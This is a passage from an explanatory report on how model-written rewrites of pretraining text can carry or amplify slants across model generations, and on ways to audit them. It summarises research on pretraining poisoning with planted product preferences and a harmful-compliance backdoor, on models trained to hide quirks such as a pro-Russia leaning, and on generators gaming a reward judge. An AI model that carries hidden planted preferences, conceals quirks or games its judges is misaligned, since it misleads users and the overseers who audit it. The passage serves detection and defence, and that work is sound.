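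The best evidence from actual pretraining on mixed data comes from an older paper, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. In one attack, they planted text that favored one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson printers, or that made false comparisons, such as saying California is larger than Texas. After post-training, the models still favored the planted answers more than untampered models did. This attack needed no trigger, so it would affect anyone who asked about the subject.

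In a separate set of models, a backdoor meant to make them comply with harmful requests no longer worked after post-training. This fits the earlier suggestion that post-training weakens a slant less when developers don't train against it.

Zhang and colleagues warn that pretraining from scratch may differ greatly from fine-tuning, and that their own models saw only about 5% of the text in a full training run. Their planted documents also had advantages that a slanted rewrite would lack. The researchers wrote them as chats between a user and an assistant, the same format they later used to test the models, and stated a preference outright in each one. The attack used 100 million tokens for 100 comparisons, or at least a million for each, which is probably much more than the clean text contained about the same pair of printers. A generator that only softened complaints about HP would have far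 less influence per page, but it could soften them on every page about HP printers in the crawl.

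## Repeated rewriting and successive model generations

A student model that picks up a slant may later generate the training text for the next student. Even a small slant would be a serious problem if it grew with each generation. In some experiments, bias increased over several rounds of training, but in the broadest set of runs, traits mostly stayed the same or faded.

A slant could build up when the same model repeatedly paraphrases its own output, or when each new model trains on text that the previous one wrote. Corpus builders mostly rewrite a page once, but NVIDIA translated some web pages and then rephrased them, and a web crawl can include pages that another model has already rewritten.

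Repeated training can also cause model collapse, which *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes as an erosion of the rarer parts of the original data. Unusual words, facts and opinions disappear first, and later models can become repetitive or incoherent. A collapsing model might, for example, lose the rarest arguments on both sides of the nuclear power debate. This loss of variety differs from a growing slant, which moves text in one direction and might leave the model fluent.

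### One text, rewritten many times

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 steps. At every step, one of six models rephrased the text without changing its meaning, wrote a new text inspired by it, or continued it. They ran each chain five times and scored every version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

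They then fitted a line that predicts a text's score at the end of the chain from its score at the start:

final = I + s × initial

If s is between −1 and 1, repeatedly feeding the final text into another chain moves the score closer to a stable point at I/(1 − s). Perez and colleagues call this point an attractor and use 1 − s as its strength. For example, if I is 0.2 and s is 0.6 for positivity, the stable point is 0.5. A hostile text at −0.5 then ends the chain at −0.1, while an enthusiastic one at 0.8 ends at 0.68. The shift depends on the source text's score and shrinks as that score approaches the stable point, so repeated rewriting can't increase a slant of this kind forever.

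Every combination of model, task and property had a stable point, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because errors in scoring the first text and the fixed ends of a scale both tend to push s below 1. Differences in the strength of the pull are more informative. The pull was weakest for rephrasing and strongest for continuing a text, which suggests that textbook-style generation would drift more than rephrasing. Among the properties, toxicity had the strongest pull and fell almost to zero within a few steps, while rephrasing left the spread of positivity scores largely intact. But if people mostly write about a subject in anger, removing rude language would probably also remove some of the criticism.

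The stable points also differed between models, and a single pass didn't always predict where a chain would end up. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's first versions were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's. Certainty is also hard to predict from one pass. It kept rising over five paraphrases of X-ray sentences but barely changed after the first paraphrase of scientific findings.

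Facts may not settle in the same way. Mohamed and colleagues had two small models translate 450 short documents from English into another language and back, 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000, and after 50 it was that the bus had received $50,000 in compensation. With Llama 3.1 8B, factual accuracy on news fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French, perhaps because Thai was rarer in the model's training data.

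In a smaller test, models rephrased 30 news articles 100 times without translating them. The articles lost facts more steadily, and the losses hadn't leveled off by the end. This is compatible with a stable level of positivity, because many different stories can be equally positive.

Mohamed and colleagues measured how much of the original survived, not which side the errors favored, so their results aren't evidence of slant. They found that at a temperature near zero, which is close to greedy decoding, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Greedy decoding made certainty shifts slightly more common, so it may limit the damage from repeated rewriting but leave the slant from the first pass in place.

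### A Bayesian argument for growth

The theoretical case that slant grows under repeated training comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats each model as a learner with a prior, P₀(h), the probability it gives to each hypothesis h before reading anything. A hypothesis could be a rule for answering questions or a preferred way of writing about a topic.

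The learner reads data d from its predecessor and updates its beliefs:

P(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × P₀(h)

Each learner adopts the most probable hypothesis and writes new data based on it. The next learner starts from the same prior, so the prior influences every generation, while the original text directly influences only the first learner. Ren and colleagues prove that, after enough generations, the learners assign all probability to a hypothesis at a peak of the prior.

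A small invented case shows how this works. There are two hypotheses, that documents about nuclear power are favorable 70% of the time or only 30% of the time, and the prior gives the first a probability of 60%. Each learner reads four documents. If two are favorable and two are critical, the evidence is even and the prior decides, so the learner adopts the favorable hypothesis. As a result, a chain on the critical hypothesis switches to the favorable one with a probability of 0.348 per generation, but a chain on the favorable hypothesis switches back with a probability of only 0.084. In the long run, the share of generations on the favorable hypothesis is

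0.348 / (0.348 + 0.084) ≈ 81%

A 60% leaning has become an 81% leaning. (In Ren and colleagues' idealized version it goes all the way to 100%.)

The result depends on several assumptions, including that the learner always adopts the most probable hypothesis. If it instead picked a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability, the long-run share would equal the prior, 60%, rather than growing beyond it.

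The number of generations also has to be large relative to the amount of data passed on in each generation. With 100 documents per generation instead of four, a chain on the critical hypothesis would switch about once in 45,000 generations, so any leaning the first model had would in practice persist. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) similarly says of its own fine-tuning experiments that passing on 50,000 passages per generation slows the growth of bias without eliminating it.

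The argument also assumes that each model learns only from its predecessor's output, whereas pretraining corpora usually include human text. Ren and colleagues do allow for a filter between generations that rules out some hypotheses, and a well-chosen filter can steer the chain away from a harmful hypothesis. In their main test of the theory, four language models used examples in the prompt to work out which objects switch on a light. This tested repeated learning without retraining any of the models.

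### Political bias in GPT-2

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 American political articles split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a continuation for each short block of every article, producing a synthetic dataset of the same size. They fine-tuned the next generation on that dataset and repeated the process for ten generations.

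A classifier labeled 46.8% of the articles right-leaning before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles raised that share to 53.7%, and the share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth synthetic generation before leveling off. Since about a third of the articles were centrist throughout, almost none could have leaned left at the peak.

The classifier has an F1 score of 0.92 on human articles, but GPT-2's later output was often repetitive, which could have affected the labels. Even before training, only about 5% of the output leaned left, compared with a third of the source articles, so some of the apparent lean may come from how the classifier treats GPT-2's prose. A constant error wouldn't explain the rise, but an error that grew as the text deteriorated might.

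GPT-2 also generated its text deterministically. If it always chose the most probable next word (greedy decoding), its method resembles Ren and colleagues' assumption that the learner adopts the most probable hypothesis. A model with a modest preference for one framing could then use that framing nearly every time, and the next model would learn a stronger preference.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate this bias from model collapse. In the first version of the paper, they reported that two of their three countermeasures reduced both. They later found that one of those two did not stop the bias from growing when GPT-2 started from centrist articles alone. The parts of the network whose changes tracked the bias were largely different from those whose changes tracked text quality. Developers who prevent collapse therefore can't assume that a slant will stop growing.

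### Traits that mostly persist or fade

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and seven traits, including flattery, hopelessness, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they call bliss. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They fine-tuned a model on a few examples of a trait, had it write new text, trained a fresh copy of the original model on that text, and repeated the cycle.

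The runs closest to pretraining used documents instead of chat answers. The model received a neutral opening, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, and wrote the rest. Another model scored the trait from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if the score rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth cycle or later. Only 12 of 270 runs met that standard.

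The exceptions were also fragile. With Qwen3-32B, bliss and misaligned behavior grew when each cycle used 30 documents but not when it used 50. In the chat experiments, Roe and colleagues repeated some of the runs that had shown growth, using new random seeds. The trait grew in 43 of 170 repeats when they reused the model that had first learned it, but in only one of 170 when they also retrained that model.

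Growth usually damaged the text. One model scored close to the maximum for superstitious optimism, but most of its answers had turned into repeated emojis. A developer would notice such a collapse, so it provides some protection against this kind of growth.

Traits grew reliably only in continual preference training. Roe and colleagues trained on pairs of answers, always taking the preferred answer from the latest model and the rejected one from the original, and each cycle started from the latest model's parameters. Superstitious optimism and bliss grew strongly while the answers stayed fairly coherent, although sentences became shorter. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model.

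A simplified calculation shows why the method matters. Let g be how much stronger the trait is than in the original model. A student that imitates its predecessor's text ends up with r × g, where r is at most about 1 because copying loses something. Preference training also pushes the student away from the original model, in proportion to the existing difference:

g(next) = g + ηg = (1 + η) × g

If η is 0.2, the trait becomes about six times as strong after ten cycles. Continuing from the latest parameters isn't enough on its own to strengthen the trait, which didn't grow when Roe and colleagues did this with documents and no preference pairs.

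Preference training is part of post-training, so this result is more relevant to the generator than to the student's pretraining. A developer who keeps updating a chat model on users' preferences could strengthen one of the model's attitudes and then use it to rewrite a corpus.

The experiments were small, and most used no more than about a thousand examples per cycle. The 15-point threshold for amplification is also high for the kind of slant that matters here, since a trait that rose by 10 points and stayed there would not count as amplified.

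### Gender bias over five rounds

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied a bias that models already have, the link between gender and occupation. They trained the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies, balanced across 28 professions. They then had the model write a new set by continuing the first 30 tokens of each human biography, and trained it on that set. They repeated this for five rounds, either continuing from the latest parameters or restarting each time.

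They measured bias in several ways. The recognition gap compares how often the model correctly identifies a profession in men's and women's biographies, and combines the differences across professions into one figure. CrowS-Pairs measures how often the model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences, with 50% meaning no preference. SoFA measures how much the probability of a stereotyped statement varies with the gender it mentions. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU.

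The table shows the results with continued parameters. It lists the scores of a control model, trained repeatedly on the human biographies, beside those of the model with the same number of training rounds.

| Synthetic rounds | SoFA | CrowS-Pairs | Recognition gap | Gap in control | MMLU | MMLU in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.509 | 57.8% | 13.2 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 0.649 | 61.3% | 15.8 | 12.6 | 42.0 | 40.3 |
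| 2 | 0.758 | 56.9% | 15.4 | 11.3 | 39.5 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 0.829 | 57.2% | 15.9 | 12.4 | 35.5 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 0.895 | 59.1% | 20.4 | 12.6 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| 5 | 1.020 | 55.6% | 19.4 | – | 32.1 | – |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias rises before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this, since the SoFA bias score rose from 0.509 to 0.649 while MMLU barely changed. But most of the increase in SoFA came later, while MMLU fell by about ten points, so the model was also losing general knowledge. The CrowS-Pairs bias score rose in the first round but ended lower than it began.

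Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell in every round, from 16.07 to 10.55. This is weak evidence that the model was working well, because Proskurina and colleagues measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and text written by a model is usually easier for a similar model to predict.

The control model's MMLU score fell about as much, so the decline probably comes mostly from repeated training on short biographies, whoever wrote them. But the control model's recognition gap stayed between 11 and 13, while the gap for the model trained on synthetic text reached 20.4. That difference is the paper's best evidence that synthetic text increases bias. The paper has no control scores for SoFA, so repeated training on biographies could account for some of the rise in that score.

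The results for individual professions show a pattern but are very noisy. For nurses, the gap in favor of women's biographies widened from 9 to 43 points over the five rounds. For fashion and other models, a 21-point gap in favor of women became a 24-point gap in favor of men in a single round.

The evidence for steady growth was weaker when the model generated biographies from three complete examples instead of an opening. SoFA was unchanged after the first round. The recognition gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth, when the model did no better than guessing on MMLU. A collapsing model can evidently lose a measured bias along with its other abilities.

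### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of trait. Roe and colleagues mostly planted tendencies that the original model showed only weakly, then kept returning to that model. Wang and colleagues and Proskurina and colleagues tracked biases that their models had from the start. Ren and colleagues argue that every generation is pulled toward the prior, so a bias already in the prior should grow and a planted one should fade. Their theory therefore fits both sets of results better than their paper's title suggests, although no experiment has compared a native and a planted trait in the same model.

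Continuing from the latest parameters also makes growth more likely. When Proskurina and colleagues restarted the model each round, the recognition gap jumped to 17.5 after one round of synthetic text and was 17.9 after five. SoFA was 0.661 after the first round and 0.656 after the fifth. Both measures fluctuated in between, but neither climbed steadily the way SoFA did with continued parameters. Apart from the initial jump, this looks much more like the persistence Roe and colleagues reported than like runaway growth.

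The volume of data matters too, since Roe and colleagues found growth only rarely, and mostly with very small samples, where a few unusual documents can change the next model a lot. But volume can't be the whole explanation, because Proskurina and colleagues used far more text per round and still found growth.

Model size is harder to assess. The two studies that found that existing biases grew used GPT-2 and a 0.5-billion-parameter model, while Roe and colleagues used models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The studies also examined different traits, so size may not explain the difference in results.

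Finally, the studies define growth differently. In GPT-2, the share of right-leaning articles rose 13.9 points between fine-tuning on human text and its peak. The scales aren't equivalent, but a rise of that size would have fallen just short of Roe and colleagues' threshold.

All three training studies started each run from an already pretrained model, so their results can't be used to estimate how fast a slant grows across successive generations of commercial models. Another reason is that commercial models are trained mostly on text their predecessors didn't write.

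### Inheritance without growth

A slant can pass from one model generation to the next without growing. With enough examples per cycle, Roe and colleagues' models kept the mystical tone at roughly the same level for 20 cycles. Roe and colleagues regard this as good news for safety, because each generation is at worst about as affected as the last. It also means that a slant nobody has noticed doesn't go away by itself.

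Raw text in the corpus should weaken what each student inherits, since it dilutes the generator's shift b on a subject to q × b, where q is the synthetic share on that subject. Suppose the student passes on a fraction c of this diluted shift when it becomes the generator, and adds a shift u of its own, perhaps from post-training. The next generator's shift is then

b(next) = u + c × q × b

Suppose the first shift is 0.2, the synthetic share is 30%, and the student model fully reproduces the shift in its training data (c = 1). If later models add no shift, it falls to 0.06 in the next generation and 0.018 in the one after, so a slant introduced once would soon become negligible. But if every model adds 0.2, as might happen when a developer uses the same post-training each time, the shift rises to 0.26 and then levels off at 0.2/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.29. With a synthetic share of 70%, it levels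 off at about 0.67.

Nobody has measured c for a rephrased pretraining corpus. It could be above 1, since students in some of the poisoning experiments showed a planted trait more often than their generators did. The synthetic share q may also be higher than a builder thinks, because the builder will count any rewrites in the web crawl as raw text.

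## Ways to find and reduce a slant, and how well they work

The best-supported way to find a slant is to compare rewrites with their sources one subject at a time. This is feasible even for a very large corpus, though no corpus builder appears to have published such an audit. The method misses slants on subjects nobody checks and traits that pass through faithful paraphrases. Builders can also change the pipeline to reduce a slant, but they have tested most of these changes for their effect on benchmark scores, not on attitudes.

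### How many pairs an audit needs

Suppose an auditor scores n pairs of source and rewrite on one subject and averages the shift d. Let δ be the smallest average shift worth finding, in standard deviations of d. The audit then needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

pairs, where z₁ depends on the acceptable rate of false alarms and z₂ on the chance of catching a real shift. For a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching the shift, these are 1.96 and 0.84. If δ is 0.1,

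n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² = 784

In the first numerical example of slant, the generator's shift of 0.05 was a tenth of the random error on a single page.

An auditor who tested 500 subjects this way would expect 25 false alarms from a generator with no slant. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by 500 keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%. This raises z₁ to 3.89 and n to about 2,240 pairs per subject. The total is 1.1 million pairs, less than one in a thousand of FinePhrase's 1.35 billion samples. Detecting a shift half as large would take four times as many pairs.

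*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) reports what this kind of judging cost. The open model Qwen3-32B judged 105,882 pairs of texts for helpfulness for $1,053 and 110,448 pairs of summaries for $2,112. At one to two cents a pair, the audit would cost $11,000 to $21,000, or double that if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Most of the cost came from long outputs of more than 12,000 tokens per pair. At the same token prices, a judge that read 1,000 tokens and wrote 500 would cost about $1,300 for both orders.

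Niklaus and colleagues needed about 14,700 H100 hours to generate FinePhrase, or $29,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. They estimate about 352,000 hours for the 400 billion tokens of *Recycling the Web*, or $700,000 at the same rate. An audit with short verdicts would therefore add less than 5% to the cost of even FinePhrase, the cheaper corpus, though long verdicts in both orders could cost more than generating it.

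The auditor also has to find the pages on each subject, and some subjects won't have 2,240 of them. A request for encyclopedia prose changes the tone of every page, but comparing each subject's shift with the average for the other 499 removes that common change. A shift that affects all subjects, such as a general rise in certainty, will show up in the overall average instead. Scoring favorable and critical sources separately also helps, since their shifts can cancel within a subject, as they did for Democrats on Grokipedia.

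### Judges with the generator's slant

More pairs reduce random error but not the judge's bias. If the judge's errors on subject k average mₖ, the audit measures

bₖ + mₖ

A judge that treats mildly favorable wording about nuclear power as neutral has a negative mₖ there, which could hide a positive bₖ completely.

Language models used as judges tend to favor text from related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge one another's answers in 9,312 comparisons. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges. Familiarity may partly explain this, since judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and accounting for that reduced the effect by 61%. In 55.4% of comparisons, the judge also picked a different winner when the two answers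 swapped places.

A judge's bias toward a student model also depends on how closely the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports an average bias of 23.6% when the data came from the judge itself, 8.9% when it came from another model in the same family, and 2.8% when it came from a different family. But no standard correction would work for every judge. In *Play Favorites* (2025), the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

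These studies measured which answers judges prefer, not whether judges overlook a slant, but they are still a good reason to choose a judge from outside the generator's family. In Belem and colleagues' study of certainty, the judge was gpt-5.4-mini, and its relative gpt-5.4-nano had the lowest average distortion, at 30.0%. The judge may have been lenient, but a simpler explanation is that gpt-5.4-nano mostly kept the source's verbs and phrases such as "We find", which Belem and colleagues noticed when they read some of the outputs.

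A panel of judges from several families is safer than one judge, as long as their slants differ. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's makeup altered 18.5% of outcomes relative to a balanced panel. An auditor can also test a judge on texts with a known change. When Belem and colleagues did this for certainty, older classifiers missed shifts that the researchers had introduced deliberately. The same test would work for attitudes. The auditor could add "sensibly" to a few hundred news stories about closures and count how often the judge detects the change, then repeat the test for other subjects.

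### Subjects nobody thought to check

Other methods compare two collections of text without a list of subjects chosen in advance. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), GPT-3 read small samples from each collection and proposed 60 descriptions of how they differed. A second model then checked each description on a larger sample. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) let the user state what kind of difference to look for and added a strict significance test.

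Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced most of this reading with a count. A model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each document, and a sparse autoencoder breaks its internal activations into tens of thousands of features, most with a short label such as "mentions of dogs". For each feature, they calculate

share of documents with it in collection A − share in collection B

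and list the features with the largest differences. Finding differences by having language models read the texts cost two to eight times as much.

The same features can reveal that two things occur together unusually often. Jiang and colleagues hid ten generated texts among 990 ordinary ones. In one version, the hidden texts expressed conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone. The feature method found the link between economics and conservatism. A language model that read all 1,000 texts found the planted patterns only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

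That is encouraging for finding a narrow slant, but the hidden texts were openly political and the method has not been tried on a rephrased corpus. The features record only whether a concept appears anywhere in a document, so they would probably miss a change that moved the objectors to the first sentence. About 4,000 of the 65,536 features had no label, possibly because the company that released them had removed many it considered harmful. An auditor looking for a slant on an offensive subject might therefore have no feature for it. A person also has to sort through the long lists of differences, and anything suspicious has to be checked with a paired comparison on fresh pages.

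*Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?* (2025) uses embeddings to test whether original texts and their paraphrases group differently. This kind of test is less useful for finding a slant, because it can show that rewriting changed the collection but not in which direction.

### Traits that the wording doesn't show

Faithful paraphrases can pass on a preference that neither a reader nor a judge would notice. To find such preferences, Hu and colleagues developed a method called SALVE, which searches for the system prompt s that best explains a dataset. It looks for the lowest value of

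loss(s) = −average of log p(response | request, s)

In theory, the generator's actual prompt gives the lowest loss. On number sequences from generators prompted to love an animal, the prompt SALVE recovered named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. When Hu and colleagues diluted the data with unrelated numbers, the recovered prompt named the animal whenever the data still affected a student model. SALVE was much less reliable when they added the preference to the generator's activations instead of its prompt. This is a concern because a corpus builder's generator would more likely have acquired its attitudes in training than from a prompt.

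In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a dataset's effect on a model before training on it. They averaged the model's activations over the dataset, added that average to the same model's activations as it answered questions about its favorites, and recorded how its answers changed. Keyword searches and GPT-4o had found nothing suspicious in the data. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favorite.

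| Planted favorite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The prediction got the direction right in three of four cases, but it greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan. The researchers also tried several strengths for the added average and reported the best result, which an auditor couldn't do without knowing the outcome. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests another possible test, since the gradients from some biased datasets correlate with the vector that produced the bias.

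All of these tests used fine-tuning data. In a corpus of web rewrites, the prompt that best explained the text would probably describe its encyclopedic style and might not include a faint preference.

### What RePro rewards

A builder can also train the generator to stay closer to its source. In *RePro*, the generator wrote eight rewrites of each page, and training made it more likely to write ones with a high reward:

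r = 3 × quality gain + similarity + structure + length

The quality gain is the rewrite's score minus the source's, as rated by DataMan, a model that considers 13 criteria such as coherence and topic focus and gives up to 5 points overall. The other three terms are the faithfulness rewards, and each is either 1 or 0:

- Similarity is 1 if the two texts have a BERTScore of at least 0.65. BERTScore uses embeddings to match each token in one text with the closest token in the other.
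- Structure is 1 if a language model judges that both texts have the same format, such as plain text or Markdown.
- Length is 1 if the rewrite is no more than 1.25 times as long as the source.

None of these rewards measures framing, certainty or attitude. The similarity reward comes closest, but it gives no extra credit for scores above 0.65. The length reward discourages additions but not omissions, so a rewrite that left out the residents' objections would still get the full point. One extra quality point is worth as much as all three faithfulness rewards together. If DataMan preferred confident prose, training could make certainty inflation worse.

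Even so, the rewards improved faithfulness in the ordinary sense. The average BERTScore was 0.75, compared with 0.69 when the same model was only prompted. Removing the faithfulness rewards lowered a small student model's average benchmark score from 0.217 to 0.195, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Rephrasing 72 billion tokens took 727 to 1,728 H100 hours, including the generator's training, which is less than the 2,095 hours for WRAP's method.

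*RePro* suggests using checklists as a reward in future work. A checklist could be used to check whether a rewrite keeps the source's hedges and both sides' arguments, although a generator trained against a judge may learn to exploit flaws the judge misses. Prompt instructions are simpler, and with one of them, increases and decreases in certainty roughly balanced out.

### Raw text and several generators

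Mixing in raw text dilutes a slant, and developers already have a reason to do it because it can improve benchmark scores. When Niklaus and colleagues trained models on tutorial rewrites, the models averaged 12.32 on benchmarks with synthetic text alone and 14.30 when half the text was raw. With math rewrites, the difference was only 0.11 points.

The raw half of the mix does little to dilute a slant on subjects that the raw text rarely covers. A builder could fix this by including the source of every rewrite, which would keep the synthetic share near 50% on each subject if sources and rewrites are of similar length. But this lowers benchmark scores when the sources are poor. Niklaus and colleagues' student models averaged 12.99 when rewrites of low-quality pages were mixed with high-quality raw text, and only 9.63 when the raw text was low-quality too. Builders who go by benchmark scores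 will therefore tend to leave the poor sources out.

Using several generators averages their shifts. If two generators write equal amounts of text about nuclear power, and one shifts it by +0.2 and the other by −0.1, the average shift is

½ × 0.2 + ½ × (−0.1) = 0.05

Combining generators from different model families could reduce a political slant, because the families lean in different directions. It would reduce a slant toward certainty much less, since most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested made text more certain. A second generator is probably more valuable as a check. If two generators rewrite the same 2,240 pages and one set comes out more favorable, at least one generator has a slant. If the sets are equally favorable, the generators could still share a slant. Nobody appears to have tested whether combining generators reduces a slant in a student model.

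Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tried to pass on a generator's math ability without its preference for a particular animal. Training for more passes on fewer examples worked well, as did inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the unwanted trait. They also tried paraphrasing the data and mixing in examples from a trusted model, but don't count either among the effective methods, so mixing may not be the best defense against hidden traits.

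### Keeping records

A builder can run a paired audit only if they can match each rewrite to its source. A useful provenance record would also include the exact version of the generator, the prompt, the sampling settings and whether the generator refused. With these records, a builder could count refusals by subject, or remove one generator's output after discovering a problem. A checksum of the generator's weights would let the builder detect that someone had swapped in a tampered copy, but not that the developer had released a slanted model.

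Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking provenance and testing the generator directly to defend against traits that content filters miss, but they tried neither. Provenance records can't show that text is slanted, and they don't cover rewrites that a web crawl collects as ordinary pages.

### Testing the generator first

Asking a generator for its opinions is a quick but unreliable way to find a slant. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews evidence that chat training often reduces the bias models express openly while implicit bias persists. In one case, models showed little prejudice when a prompt mentioned race but a good deal when the text was in African American English. Belem and colleagues also found that a model's agreement with a claim didn't predict how the claim's certainty changed.

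It is better to test the generator on the rewriting it will do. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used 1,018 political events that left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets had all covered. It prompted models to summarize the news neutrally, then compared each summary's embedding with those of the left-leaning and right-leaning articles. A corpus builder could do the same with the actual rephrasing prompt. Because similar embeddings may reflect shared vocabulary instead of shared opinion, the builder could also write two versions of a story that differ only in which party is accused, and check whether the generator softens one more than the other.

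A tampered generator might behave well in such tests. Prasanna and colleagues studied 14 models that other researchers had trained to hide a quirk, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained a student on each model's answers to ordinary requests, then asked the student and the original about hidden behavior. Under the most direct prompt, the original models disclosed the quirk in 22% of answers on average, compared with 65% for the students at their peak. The gain was much smaller when the student was a different, smaller model. This method has been tried only on quirks that researchers planted, but it could help a builder who can train a copy of the generator.

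### Training matched students

The most direct test, so far only proposed, is to train small student models on different versions of the same pages and compare their attitudes. One student would get the raw pages, and the other two would get rewrites made by different generators from the same prompt. Comparing the two trained on rewrites is fairer, because the student trained on raw pages will also differ in style. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which traced the origins of models' cognitive biases, used fine-tuning because pretraining was too expensive.

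Niklaus and colleagues released the data from their comparisons, so another group could retrain some of their student models, which had up to 6.2 billion parameters, and test the models' attitudes.

Choosing the questions is a problem here too. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to avoid this. Two models answer the same prompts, and a third reads some of the answers and describes a possible difference between the two models. A judge then tests the description on new answers without being told which model wrote them, and a statistical correction limits the share of false findings. When Pope and colleagues gave one of two identical models a persona through its prompt, the method identified the persona in every run, even from answers to prompts on other subjects. But a persona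 is much more obvious than a slight slant, and a student that has only been pretrained may not answer questions well enough for the method to work.

Random variation between students also limits what the test can find. If the share of favorable answers varies by σ from seed to seed, and each version of the text has k students, the difference between two versions has a standard error of

σ × √(2/k)

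With a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and three students per version, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, so the test would reliably detect only a difference of about 4.6 points or more. A paired audit could find a far smaller shift in the text for much less money, but it can't measure how much of that shift a student takes on.
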